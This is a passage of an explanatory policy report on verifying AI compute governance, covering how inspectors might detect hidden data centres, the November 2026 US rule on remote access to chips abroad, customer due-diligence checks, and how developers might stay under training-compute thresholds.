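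An operator can also hide an island behind the meter of a factory or hospital. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the island, and estimates that about 235,000 American sites could each hide 16 chips. Inspectors can't find these islands from meter readings, so they have to visit hosts at random. Parshall calculates how many visits a year would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one island within two years.

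| Training run | Hidden 16-chip islands | Visits a year | Visits a year if small islands can hide in much larger hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

For comparison, the American workplace-safety agency OSHA makes about 30,000 inspections a year. Smaller runs are harder to catch because they use fewer islands. The 131 islands in the middle row occupy one in every 1,800 possible hosts, so inspectors should find one of them in about 5,300 visits over two years. Using bigger islands doesn't help the operator much. A single cluster of 2,048 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but fewer than a thousand sites use enough power to hide it, and 329 visits a year would be enough to find it.

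These estimates assume that inspectors always find an island when they visit a site that has one. An inspector walking through a steelworks could easily miss two server racks, so the real numbers would be higher. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own power.

Two years may also be too long to wait for detection. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up, but one that starts cheating after two years of mutual compliance needs only 5.74 months, because the supply of compute has kept growing. Inspections frequent enough to have a 95% chance of detecting cheating within two years would have only about a 50% chance of detecting it within 5.74 months, and the leader would still need time to respond.

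### Permits, purchases and informants

Documents can in principle reveal a site of any size, but smaller sites leave fewer of them. In the United States, data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and Epoch AI uses these permits to learn a site's address, owner and planned capacity. An operator with two racks in a factory needs no generator, so it has no such permit. Permits also record plans, which can change. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers* relays a Bloomberg report that local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved projects intended to house more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. Investigators can use such approvals to decide where to look, but not to confirm that the chips arrived.

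Purchase records can expose a single server. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a contract for a facial-recognition server at Minzu University of China, which is far too small for satellites or utilities to detect. Larger projects leave financial traces. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that secretly developing a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B under the draft treaty would take about $441 million of hardware. A buyer could split that into many small orders, but Rahman suggests that auditors could look for split chip orders the way banks look for customers who split payments to stay under reporting limits.

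Informants are more likely to expose an undeclared data centre when more people know about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) rates whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use but of unclear effectiveness, since that depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. If each insider has a 1% chance of reporting the scheme in any year, the chance that at least one reports it within two years is 18% with ten insiders and 93% with 130.

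MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a distributed run would need tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each one, and could not stay secret. That is about right for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on islands that keep to the treaty's memory limit, which Parshall calculates would need 33,838 sites. But a run of 10²⁶ FLOP under the same limit would need only 298, and one or two full-time technicians might be able to maintain them. The host sites' owners and electricians would be a bigger risk to secrecy.

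### What public trackers have located

Koopmanschap and Barten calculate from Epoch AI's data that researchers had located the facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI's newest estimate is that its database covered 46% of global AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30–79%. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the first is a share of chips and the second a share of computing power, and the biggest sites tend to have the fastest chips. The database now includes 96 data centres, most of them in the United States, with a combined 15.1 GW of computing equipment.

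Epoch AI's coverage of data centres can't be used to estimate the chance of finding a hidden one, because Epoch AI looks mainly for the largest sites, whose owners often announce them. Epoch AI also warns that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute.

The owners of chips are easier to trace than the buildings that house them. Epoch AI has attributed 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to a particular company. It assigns about 1.1 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a category called "Other".

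Those 4.5 million untraced chips are not a count of violations, because most owners have no duty to declare their chips, and "Other" includes small companies that don't publish what they buy. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that no definitive breakdown exists. Analysts calculate the "Other" figure by subtracting the chips they can assign from an estimate of all the chips sold. If that estimate is 5% too high, a million of the untraced chips don't exist. Even when analysts know who owns a chip, they often don't know who rents it, so they can't tell whether it is being used lawfully.

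Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, a hundred times the size that satellites can reliably find.

Governments could do better than outside researchers because they can demand sales records. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), has published a plan for a US–Chinese agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the plan, reports the plan's estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. That would leave about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million chips unaccounted for. The estimate also relies on customer records, which may not show where chips end up. The Supermicro servers allegedly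 went to China through a buyer whose purchases were on file.

### Hiding from your own government or from a rival

When a company hides a data centre from its own government, the government can read the company's electricity meters, audit its bank accounts, send inspectors and protect employees who come forward. According to Parshall, a rational operator cheats if the chance of being caught is below gain ÷ (gain + penalty). If a secret model is worth nine times the penalty, the operator cheats as long as that chance is below 90%. A government can lower this threshold by raising the penalty, for example with prison sentences.

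A state that cheats on an agreement controls most of the evidence. It can withhold utility data, issue no public permits, close its airspace and punish informants. It can also generate power off the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. The state can't easily hide the building work, which rivals can photograph from space. Some people have suggested that it could put its servers under the sea, but according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it is unclear whether that would work at the scale needed to train frontier models.

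If the operator actively conceals a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they consider the upper end difficult. The AI Futures Project reaches a similar scale using a different method. In a passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, it estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before an agreement, it could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. That share of today's chips would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000. The team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

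Random searches are unlikely to close this gap under an agreement between rival states. Under their last nuclear arms treaty, the United States and Russia allowed each other up to 18 inspections a year. Parshall's middle case requires 2,649 visits every year, more than four times the 573 inspections that took place in Iraq over six years, after a military defeat. Inspectors working under an agreement between rivals would need to know which few buildings to ask to see, and in 1991 that knowledge came from national intelligence.

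## Checking who uses computing power and for what

Finding every data centre would still not show who uses the chips inside. A company in Shanghai can rent servers in Malaysia, log in over the internet, upload its data and a training program, and download the finished model weeks later. The servers never move, so their serial numbers still match the licence, they answer a landmark server in Singapore within milliseconds, and an inspector who opens one finds a genuine chip.

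A company that rents chips can run whatever program it likes on them, while an account on someone else's AI service, whether honest or fraudulent, gives access only to a model that its developer has already trained and restricted.

### Hard drives to Malaysia

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia that March with hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models home, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law, but that the law did not treat servers with Nvidia chips as controlled goods and that data centres could make their own commercial decisions. Malaysia introduced a permit rule a month later, but it covers chips that cross the border, not people who come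 to use them.

A large upload from China would have shown up in the data centre's network traffic, but data carried in on drives in a suitcase does not. Carrying the trained model back is even easier to miss. A model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion internal values, which at two bytes each fit on a single one-terabyte drive.

### What American law allowed

The engineers' visit was probably lawful under American rules at the time. BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In BIS's view, an export happened when goods, software or controlled technology reached a foreign person. A customer who sends a job to a distant machine and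 gets the result back receives none of these.

In June 2026 BIS confirmed that chips sent anywhere outside the United States needed a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026). A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to put a server in its own building in Johor, but not to rent the same server from a Malaysian company. Megaspeed, which is suspected of selling such access to Chinese companies (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*), has said that its services are permitted.

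By August 2026, BIS was mapping how Chinese firms legally rented chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) links this review to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. It would extend the main export control law to remote access, so the Commerce Department could require a licence for it. In November, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, thought this bill or something like it would probably move forward. In early December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, still listed it among legislation on the way.

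### The rule of 19 November 2026

Without waiting for the bill, BIS issued an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November and aims to stop companies getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule restricts the supply of chips and does not treat remote access as an export, though news summaries often say it does. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

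A change of use can also trigger the rule. If an operator in Johor replaces a Malaysian bank with a Chinese AI lab as its customer, the chips may need a licence even though they have not moved. But the licence requirement depends on "knowledge", so BIS has to show what a seller or operator knew about the customer, and a login from China is not enough to prove that.

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. At the sustained speed that Parshall assumes, 750 H100s would take about 190 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than five years to reach 10²⁶. A Chinese company could train a respectable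 model below the limit, but not a frontier model.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work as a unit. A company that rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators has 7,000 chips, but no operator has exceeded the limit. No operator could notice this from its own records, so BIS would have to compare customer lists. Morrison Foerster already advises companies with several sites to consider whether BIS would count them together, and whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

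The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists exemptions for companies with American headquarters, which can receive chips in these countries without a licence but subject to monthly reports, and for recommendation systems for online shops and social media.

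### Objections and early effects

Some objections concern how the government made the rule. It took effect before the public could comment, and BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan's publication. Morrison Foerster also says some of the rule's statements about earlier data centres with Chinese customers are open to dispute. An operator would have a good defence if BIS tried to punish it for rentals that BIS's own opinions seemed to allow.

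Others object to the harm the restrictions could cause. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) reports concern about Malaysian projects that depend on Chinese demand. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Patel and colleagues favour some restrictions but warn that badly designed ones would harm American interests.

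The most important objection here is that the work may move elsewhere. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's findings, says Chinese labs may train their models at home and run them overseas. That would fit the rule's design fairly well, because a company can run copies of a finished model at many small, unconnected sites much more easily than it can train one that way.

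Suppliers reacted within days. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips told neoclouds they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies. Nvidia's own limit had been half of a customer's GPUs. Thousands of B300 chips came up for resale, many originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers, and B300 rental prices fell by about 7% in a month. AIAIAI.FYI estimates that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business.

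This is good evidence that the rule changed what suppliers do, but much weaker evidence about how much computing power Chinese companies use. Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese firms were trying to reserve capacity abroad before the rules tightened, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so nobody can judge before then whether they have complied or stopped.

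### What a customer check examines

The rule will work only if operators know who their customers are. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's requirement for "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, the operator first checks the company's registration, address and directors. The operator then traces the owners, compares all the names with government blacklists and considers whether the order makes sense for that kind of business. For example, a ten-person logistics firm should have to explain why it wants 500 AI servers.

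Ownership is the easiest part to hide. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a second, which owns 60% of the firm that rents the chips. The Chinese company controls every company in the chain, but its share of the renting firm is only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. Banks often look for owners with at least 25%, so a check that multiplied the shares and used that threshold would miss it. Following control from one company to the next would find it. Neither method finds an owner who has a nominee hold the shares under a private agreement. Investigators then have to rely on traces such as shared directors, a shared address or payments from an unexplained source.

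The customer may also be a genuine company that works for someone else. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL. If the report is right, YTL could have checked Speedmatrix without learning that Alibaba was the user. The American rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company, which seems to include this arrangement, but someone still has to ask the tenant who its customers are. Malaysia is preparing an advisory for data-centre operators.

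### The licence for a company with an empty office

Checks run by governments can also fail. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips going to China and began to review applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Under this policy the Commerce Department approved a Chinese company, New Matrix, to assemble Nvidia's H200 chips into AI servers.

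New York Times reporters visited the company's registered address, in an industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026) is the Turkish edition of their report, and *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026) summarises it in detail in Chinese. The table compares their findings with the questions in an ordinary know-your-customer (KYC) check.

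| Question | Outside evidence | What the reporters found |
|---|---|---|
| Is the company at its address? | A visit, or a call to the property manager | An empty building with wires hanging where lights should be, and a manager who had no record of the company |
| Who owns it? | Chinese corporate records and the US blacklist | Owners with links to a private equity fund that the US blacklisted in 2024 |
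| Can it do the work? | Signs of staff, products or customers | A company about 17 months old, with almost no sign online that it operated |

Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies connected with the fund, which *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) names as Wise Road Capital. No government has confirmed this. An empty registered office is weak evidence by itself, because companies often register at one address and work at another. The ownership link is more serious, since Commerce could have found it by comparing public records with its own list. New Matrix may not be an isolated case, since *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* (Tom's Hardware) refers to two approved firms with empty offices.

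The January policy also relies on the buyer to control remote access. It requires the company that finally receives the chips to run "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026). The applicant must list remote users in China and seven other countries. Under this policy, New Matrix would have been responsible for checking its remote users, even though nobody could find the company at its own address.

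Licensed chips have not necessarily arrived. Mills reports that Beijing has held up large imports of the H200 and that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong in November. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the waiting stock nearly equals Epoch AI's central estimate of the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025. If Beijing lets the chips in, the quality of these licence checks could matter about as much as smuggling.

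### What a provider can see without reading the data

Cloud providers usually promise not to look at their customers' data, and encryption may prevent them from doing so. They still need to know which machines a customer has, for how long, and how the machines connect, because they assign the hardware and send the bill. Many also measure power use and network traffic to keep the equipment running. Large training runs and chatbots tend to differ on all of these:

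| Signal | Training a large model | Running a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per job | Hundreds or thousands working as one | Small groups that work independently |
| Traffic between chips | Heavy throughout | Mostly inside each small group |
| Traffic with the outside | Little between the data going in and the model coming out | Constant, rising and falling with users' days |
| Duration | Weeks or months, then it ends | Open-ended |
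| Power | Close to the maximum, with regular dips | Varies with demand |

A regulator can also use the bill to work out the most training a customer could have done with that provider. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 1.4 million chip-hours at an H100's peak speed, so a customer billed for fewer hours cannot have done the whole run there. At Parshall's more realistic speed, the run takes about 3.5 million chip-hours. A customer billed for between 1.4 and 3.5 million could have done it, but only with unusually efficient software.

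These signals can identify typical jobs, but they are less reliable for mixed jobs or for customers who want to mislead. Some training methods have a model generate millions of answers and then learn from the best ones, so much of the computing looks like running a chatbot. A customer could also run useless calculations to smooth out power use. Providers who rent out whole buildings see less than those who manage individual servers.

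The November rule mostly avoids the need to check what customers do with computing power, because its limit counts computing power regardless of use. But the exemption for recommendation systems requires a provider to decide whether a Chinese shopping company is ranking products or training a chatbot on the same chips. Modern recommendation systems can use the same kind of neural network as chatbots, and billing records can't show which one a customer is running. Unless BIS asks for more, the evidence will probably be a signed statement from the customer.

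### Checking declared work

Better evidence would have to show that the declared work is permitted, that the chips did it, and that they did nothing else. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI work through six largely independent approaches. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies.

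Regulators could combine monitoring devices with inspections by using hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single character in the file changes the code, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from it. A device on the cables into a data centre could record a hash of everything that enters or leaves, while the operator keeps the data. Inspectors would later pick some of the records at random, and the operator would have to produce the data that matches each hash, along with the program and model that supposedly turned the input into the output. Inspectors would then rerun the work on other chips and compare the results.

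Inspectors can limit the computing needed for checks by re-running only a random sample of the work. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 equal pieces of work and 1% of the declarations are false. Re-running about 300 random pieces gives a 95% chance of including a false one and adds 3% to the computing used. If only 0.1% are false, inspectors need to re-run about 2,600 pieces, or 26%, for the same chance. Sampling therefore works well for finding widespread cheating but takes much more computing when cheating is rare.

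Comparing the results is hard because computers round at each step, so the order of additions affects the answer. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Thousands of chips working in parallel don't always add in the same order, and the differences can grow over a long training run. Inspectors therefore have to accept small mismatches, and a cheat could try to hide a slightly different job within that allowance. Checking shorter pieces of the run reduces the problem because errors have less time to build up.

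Re-running declared work also does not reveal work that the operator left out. To look for it, inspectors can compare the computing the declared work needed with what the chips could have done. A site with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the re-runs suggest that the declared work needed 540,000, a quarter of the capacity is unexplained. At Parshall's speed, that is about 5 × 10²³ FLOP a month, or a twentieth of the EU's threshold. The chips may have been idle, which is common. Power readings would help to check this, because an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one.

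This approach depends on the devices monitoring everything that goes in and out, and the reported trip to Malaysia is a reason to doubt that they would. A device on the network cables would have missed the data carried in on hard drives and any model carried out the same way. Inspectors would also have to cover or seal the storage ports, and someone would have to check what people bring through the door.

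### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies have strong reasons to resist these checks. The weights of a leading model, the billions of values it learned in training, are worth a great deal and are easy to copy. Training methods are trade secrets. Even a customer list is valuable to a competitor, and customers' data may include medical records or private messages. Rival states have still more reason to resist inspection by each other, since an inspector could be a spy.

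Hashes address part of the objection because they reveal almost nothing until an inspector asks for the data behind them. To address the rest, the re-run could take place in a sealed room on the operator's premises, on computers with no outside connection. Only the result, "match" or "no match", would leave the room, and both sides could destroy the storage afterwards. If a random procedure that neither side controls selected the samples, inspectors could not choose the records that interest them most.

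A state that supplied the computers for the sealed room could hide a transmitter inside them, while a state that accepted its rival's computers would have to trust them to report a mismatch. Chips that sign a statement of which program they are running raise a similar problem, because the chipmaker, usually an American company, controls the design. Baker and colleagues add that verification needs guardrails against abuse and the concentration of power, because a government that can see all large-scale computing could use the information for other purposes.

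Enforcing most of the November rule requires far less intrusion. BIS needs the name of each large customer's ultimate parent, the number and type of chips the customer rents, and the same facts from other operators for comparison. Providers already hold the chip counts and can report them without opening customers' files.

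## Detecting avoidance of training-compute thresholds

The chip-hours on a cloud bill set an upper bound on how much training a customer could have done with that provider. Regulators can apply the same arithmetic to a developer's whole training run, and in several places a model's legal status depends on the result. A developer that wants to stay under a compute threshold can train a smaller model, get a strong model out of less training, or report less compute than it used. All three can produce the same reported figure, but only false reporting is illegal.

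### What each threshold counts

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to the "cumulative" computing used for training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes an explanatory passage of the AI Act that extends this to any work meant to improve a model before its release. That includes pre-training (the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text), fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and generating artificial training data.

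A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers reserve chips long in advance, they usually know before the training run begins. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as test results and the number of users, so a developer that stops at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may still have to meet the duties.

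California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its training-compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Under the statute (LegiScan's *Bill Text*), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

California has no equivalent of designation. According to a California Assembly committee analysis from September 2025, lawmakers narrowed the bill by excluding models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition by regulation. Instead, the state's Department of Technology sends recommendations to the legislature, according to its page on the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, so changing the threshold takes a new law.

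New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 with the same threshold as California's law, 10²⁶ FLOP. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two laws with Illinois's. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the EU's threshold but below California's and New York's.

### Estimating a training run

The standard estimate multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

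Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training. The rest is lost while chips wait for data, exchange results or recover from failures. An H100's peak is about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in 16-bit arithmetic, which developers have mostly used for training. With 50,000 H100s at 40% utilisation:

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second

10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁹) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days

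The same cluster would pass the EU's threshold on the sixth day.

The peak speed used in the estimate has to be the one for the arithmetic used in training. H100s run about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so a developer that trained entirely in 8 bits at 40% utilisation would reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Parshall's estimates use the faster rate and so imply about half as many chips for the same run. Neither the EU's threshold nor California's gives an 8-bit operation less weight than a 16-bit one.

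Outsiders rarely know the utilisation, and near a threshold it can decide the answer. Suppose that an analyst knows for certain that 50,000 H100s trained one model for 58 days:

| Utilisation | Training compute | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 40% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | On the line |
| 50% | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

The other inputs are usually uncertain too. If a run used 40,000 to 60,000 chips for 45 to 70 days at 30–50% utilisation, the estimate ranges from 4.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of almost four. Monitoring one site may not help much, because developers also spread runs over several sites. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as examples.

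### Catching a false figure

Regulators can check a developer's figure by calculating it a second way, from the model instead of the chips. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, a standard language model needs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out the corrections:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained the 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1-405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta also reported using 30.84 million H100-hours, which at peak speed would have produced 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The two figures agree if utilisation was about 34%, which is believable. A developer that wanted to understate its total would have to falsify both the token count and the chip records, and make both fit the finished model's size.

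This check is much better at exposing large underreporting than small underreporting. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its records show 50,000 H100s running for 75 days. The implied utilisation is 28%, which a troubled run could produce. At Meta's 34%, the total would have been 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold. If the developer had reported 2 × 10²⁵, the implied utilisation would be 6%, and an inspector would have good reason to ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

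Regulators cannot use either formula to find computing that the developer left out altogether, such as a later round of reinforcement learning on another cluster. To find it, they need the workload checks that compare all of a site's chip-hours with its declared work.

### Staying under the line lawfully

A developer can report every operation honestly and still reach the same capability with less training compute, most obviously by using better algorithms and cleaner data. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques they consider potential loopholes and suggest a remedy for each.

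| Technique | Estimated effect | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning of a model below the threshold | Can add general capabilities once it exceeds about 15% of the original compute | Count fine-tuning above 15% |
| Learning from an existing model | Up to about 10 times less compute | Lower the threshold tenfold for such models, or cover any model whose teacher was above it |
| Enlarging a trained model and training the new parts | 20–76% less compute | Lower the EU threshold to 5 × 10²⁴, or 2 × 10²⁴ to be cautious |
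| Using more compute for each answer | About 100 times less training compute for 100–1,000 times more per answer | Add the equivalent training compute to the total |

In distillation, the best-known way of learning from an existing model, a smaller "student" model trains on examples or answers generated by a large "teacher" model. The tenfold reduction in compute is an upper estimate, based partly on students that are much smaller than their teachers but don't match them at everything. In the one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos plot at equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. Lowering the threshold tenfold would therefore also cover many models that gained much less from distillation.

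A developer could also train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student model trained on its outputs. Whether this avoids the rule depends on whether the rule applies to training a model or to selling it. The EU's duties mainly concern models that a developer puts on the market. California's definition depends on how the developer trained the model, and SB 53 includes a channel for large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so California's law still covers an unreleased teacher.

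Compute that developers move from training to use is harder to cover with a threshold. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would normally use about 10¹¹ FLOP to answer a request. If the developer lets it use 10¹⁴, for example by generating many attempts and keeping the best, it can perform roughly like a model trained with 100 times as much. Under Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal, regulators would treat it as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. But the compute used per answer varies between requests, and users can often choose it, so the same model could be above the threshold for one request and below it for the next. Pistillo and Villalobos also note that the extra compute makes every answer more expensive, which gives developers a commercial reason to limit it.

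### How drafters try to close the gaps

Legislators can't simply count all fine-tuning toward a training-compute threshold. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Llama alone at the end of 2024. Most fine-tuning uses less than 1% of the original compute and adds little general ability. A workable rule has to distinguish this kind of fine-tuning from retraining that developers call fine-tuning.

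Pistillo and Villalobos derive their 15% from measurements of how a model's prediction error falls with compute. The error falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, and it varies by about 1% by chance. They treat a 2% improvement as the smallest that clearly isn't luck, and the extra compute needed for it is

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4%, which they round up. The rule measures when a change becomes detectable, which is not the same as when it becomes dangerous. They acknowledge exceptions themselves: one method greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1–1% of the original compute.

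The EU set a higher threshold than 15%. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Further training by the original developer counts towards that developer's own total. An outside company could add about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP before taking on a provider's duties, compared with 1.5 × 10²⁵ under the 15% rule. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set the threshold at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for models already above 10²⁶.

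Companies can avoid a threshold set at one third of the original model's training compute by dividing further training among themselves. If four companies in turn each add 30% of the original compute, the final model has had more than twice as much training compute as the original, yet no company has crossed the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos propose adding the steps together. This would work only if each company passed its compute figures on to the next.

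Lawmakers have tried to cover the other techniques too. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, counted models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. An early draft of SB 1047 would have covered any model expected to perform as well, on common benchmarks, as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. That wording would have caught any technique that reached that performance with less compute, but it would also have forced developers to predict test results before training, and they could have disputed each prediction.

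### Bunching

Economists can test for avoidance without inspectors by looking for bunching, which means too many cases just below a rule's threshold and too few just above it. Bunching happens because people who would have ended up slightly above the threshold have a reason to stop slightly below it.

In 2010, Emmanuel Saez applied the test to American tax returns. Taxpayers clustered at the income where a tax credit for low earners stops growing, but the clustering came from the self-employed, who report their own income. Wage earners, whose employers report for them, did not cluster. This suggests that much of the clustering came from changes in what people reported, not in how much they worked. AI developers resemble the self-employed because they report their own compute.

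To run the test, the analyst sorts the cases into equal bins and leaves out the bins next to the threshold. A smooth curve fitted to the remaining bins gives the number of cases to expect in the missing ones:

excess = observed cases just below the threshold − cases predicted by the curve

relative excess = excess ÷ predicted cases

The table applies this to 105 invented models around a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, with a straight line as the curve.

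| Training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Models observed | Predicted by the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | 21 | 20 | +1 |
| 7–8 | 16 | 18 | −2 |
| 8–9 | 17 | 16 | +1 |
| 9–10 (left out of the fit) | 24 | 14 | +10 |
| 10–11 (left out of the fit) | 3 | 12 | −9 |
| 11–12 | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| 12–13 | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| 13–14 | 5 | 6 | −1 |

The bin just below the threshold holds 24 models, ten (71%) more than the predicted 14. The next bin has nine fewer than predicted, which suggests that about nine developers that would have gone slightly over the threshold stayed under it, or reported that they had. If the prediction of 14 is right, chance alone would put 24 or more models in the lower bin only about 1% of the time.

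Real data near the thresholds are much sparser than in the invented table. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page describes a database of more than 3,700 models going back to 1950, but nearly all are far too small to matter. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024 and none above 10²⁶. With a tenth as many models as in the invented table, the line would predict 1.4 models just below the threshold, and three or more would appear there by chance about one time in six.

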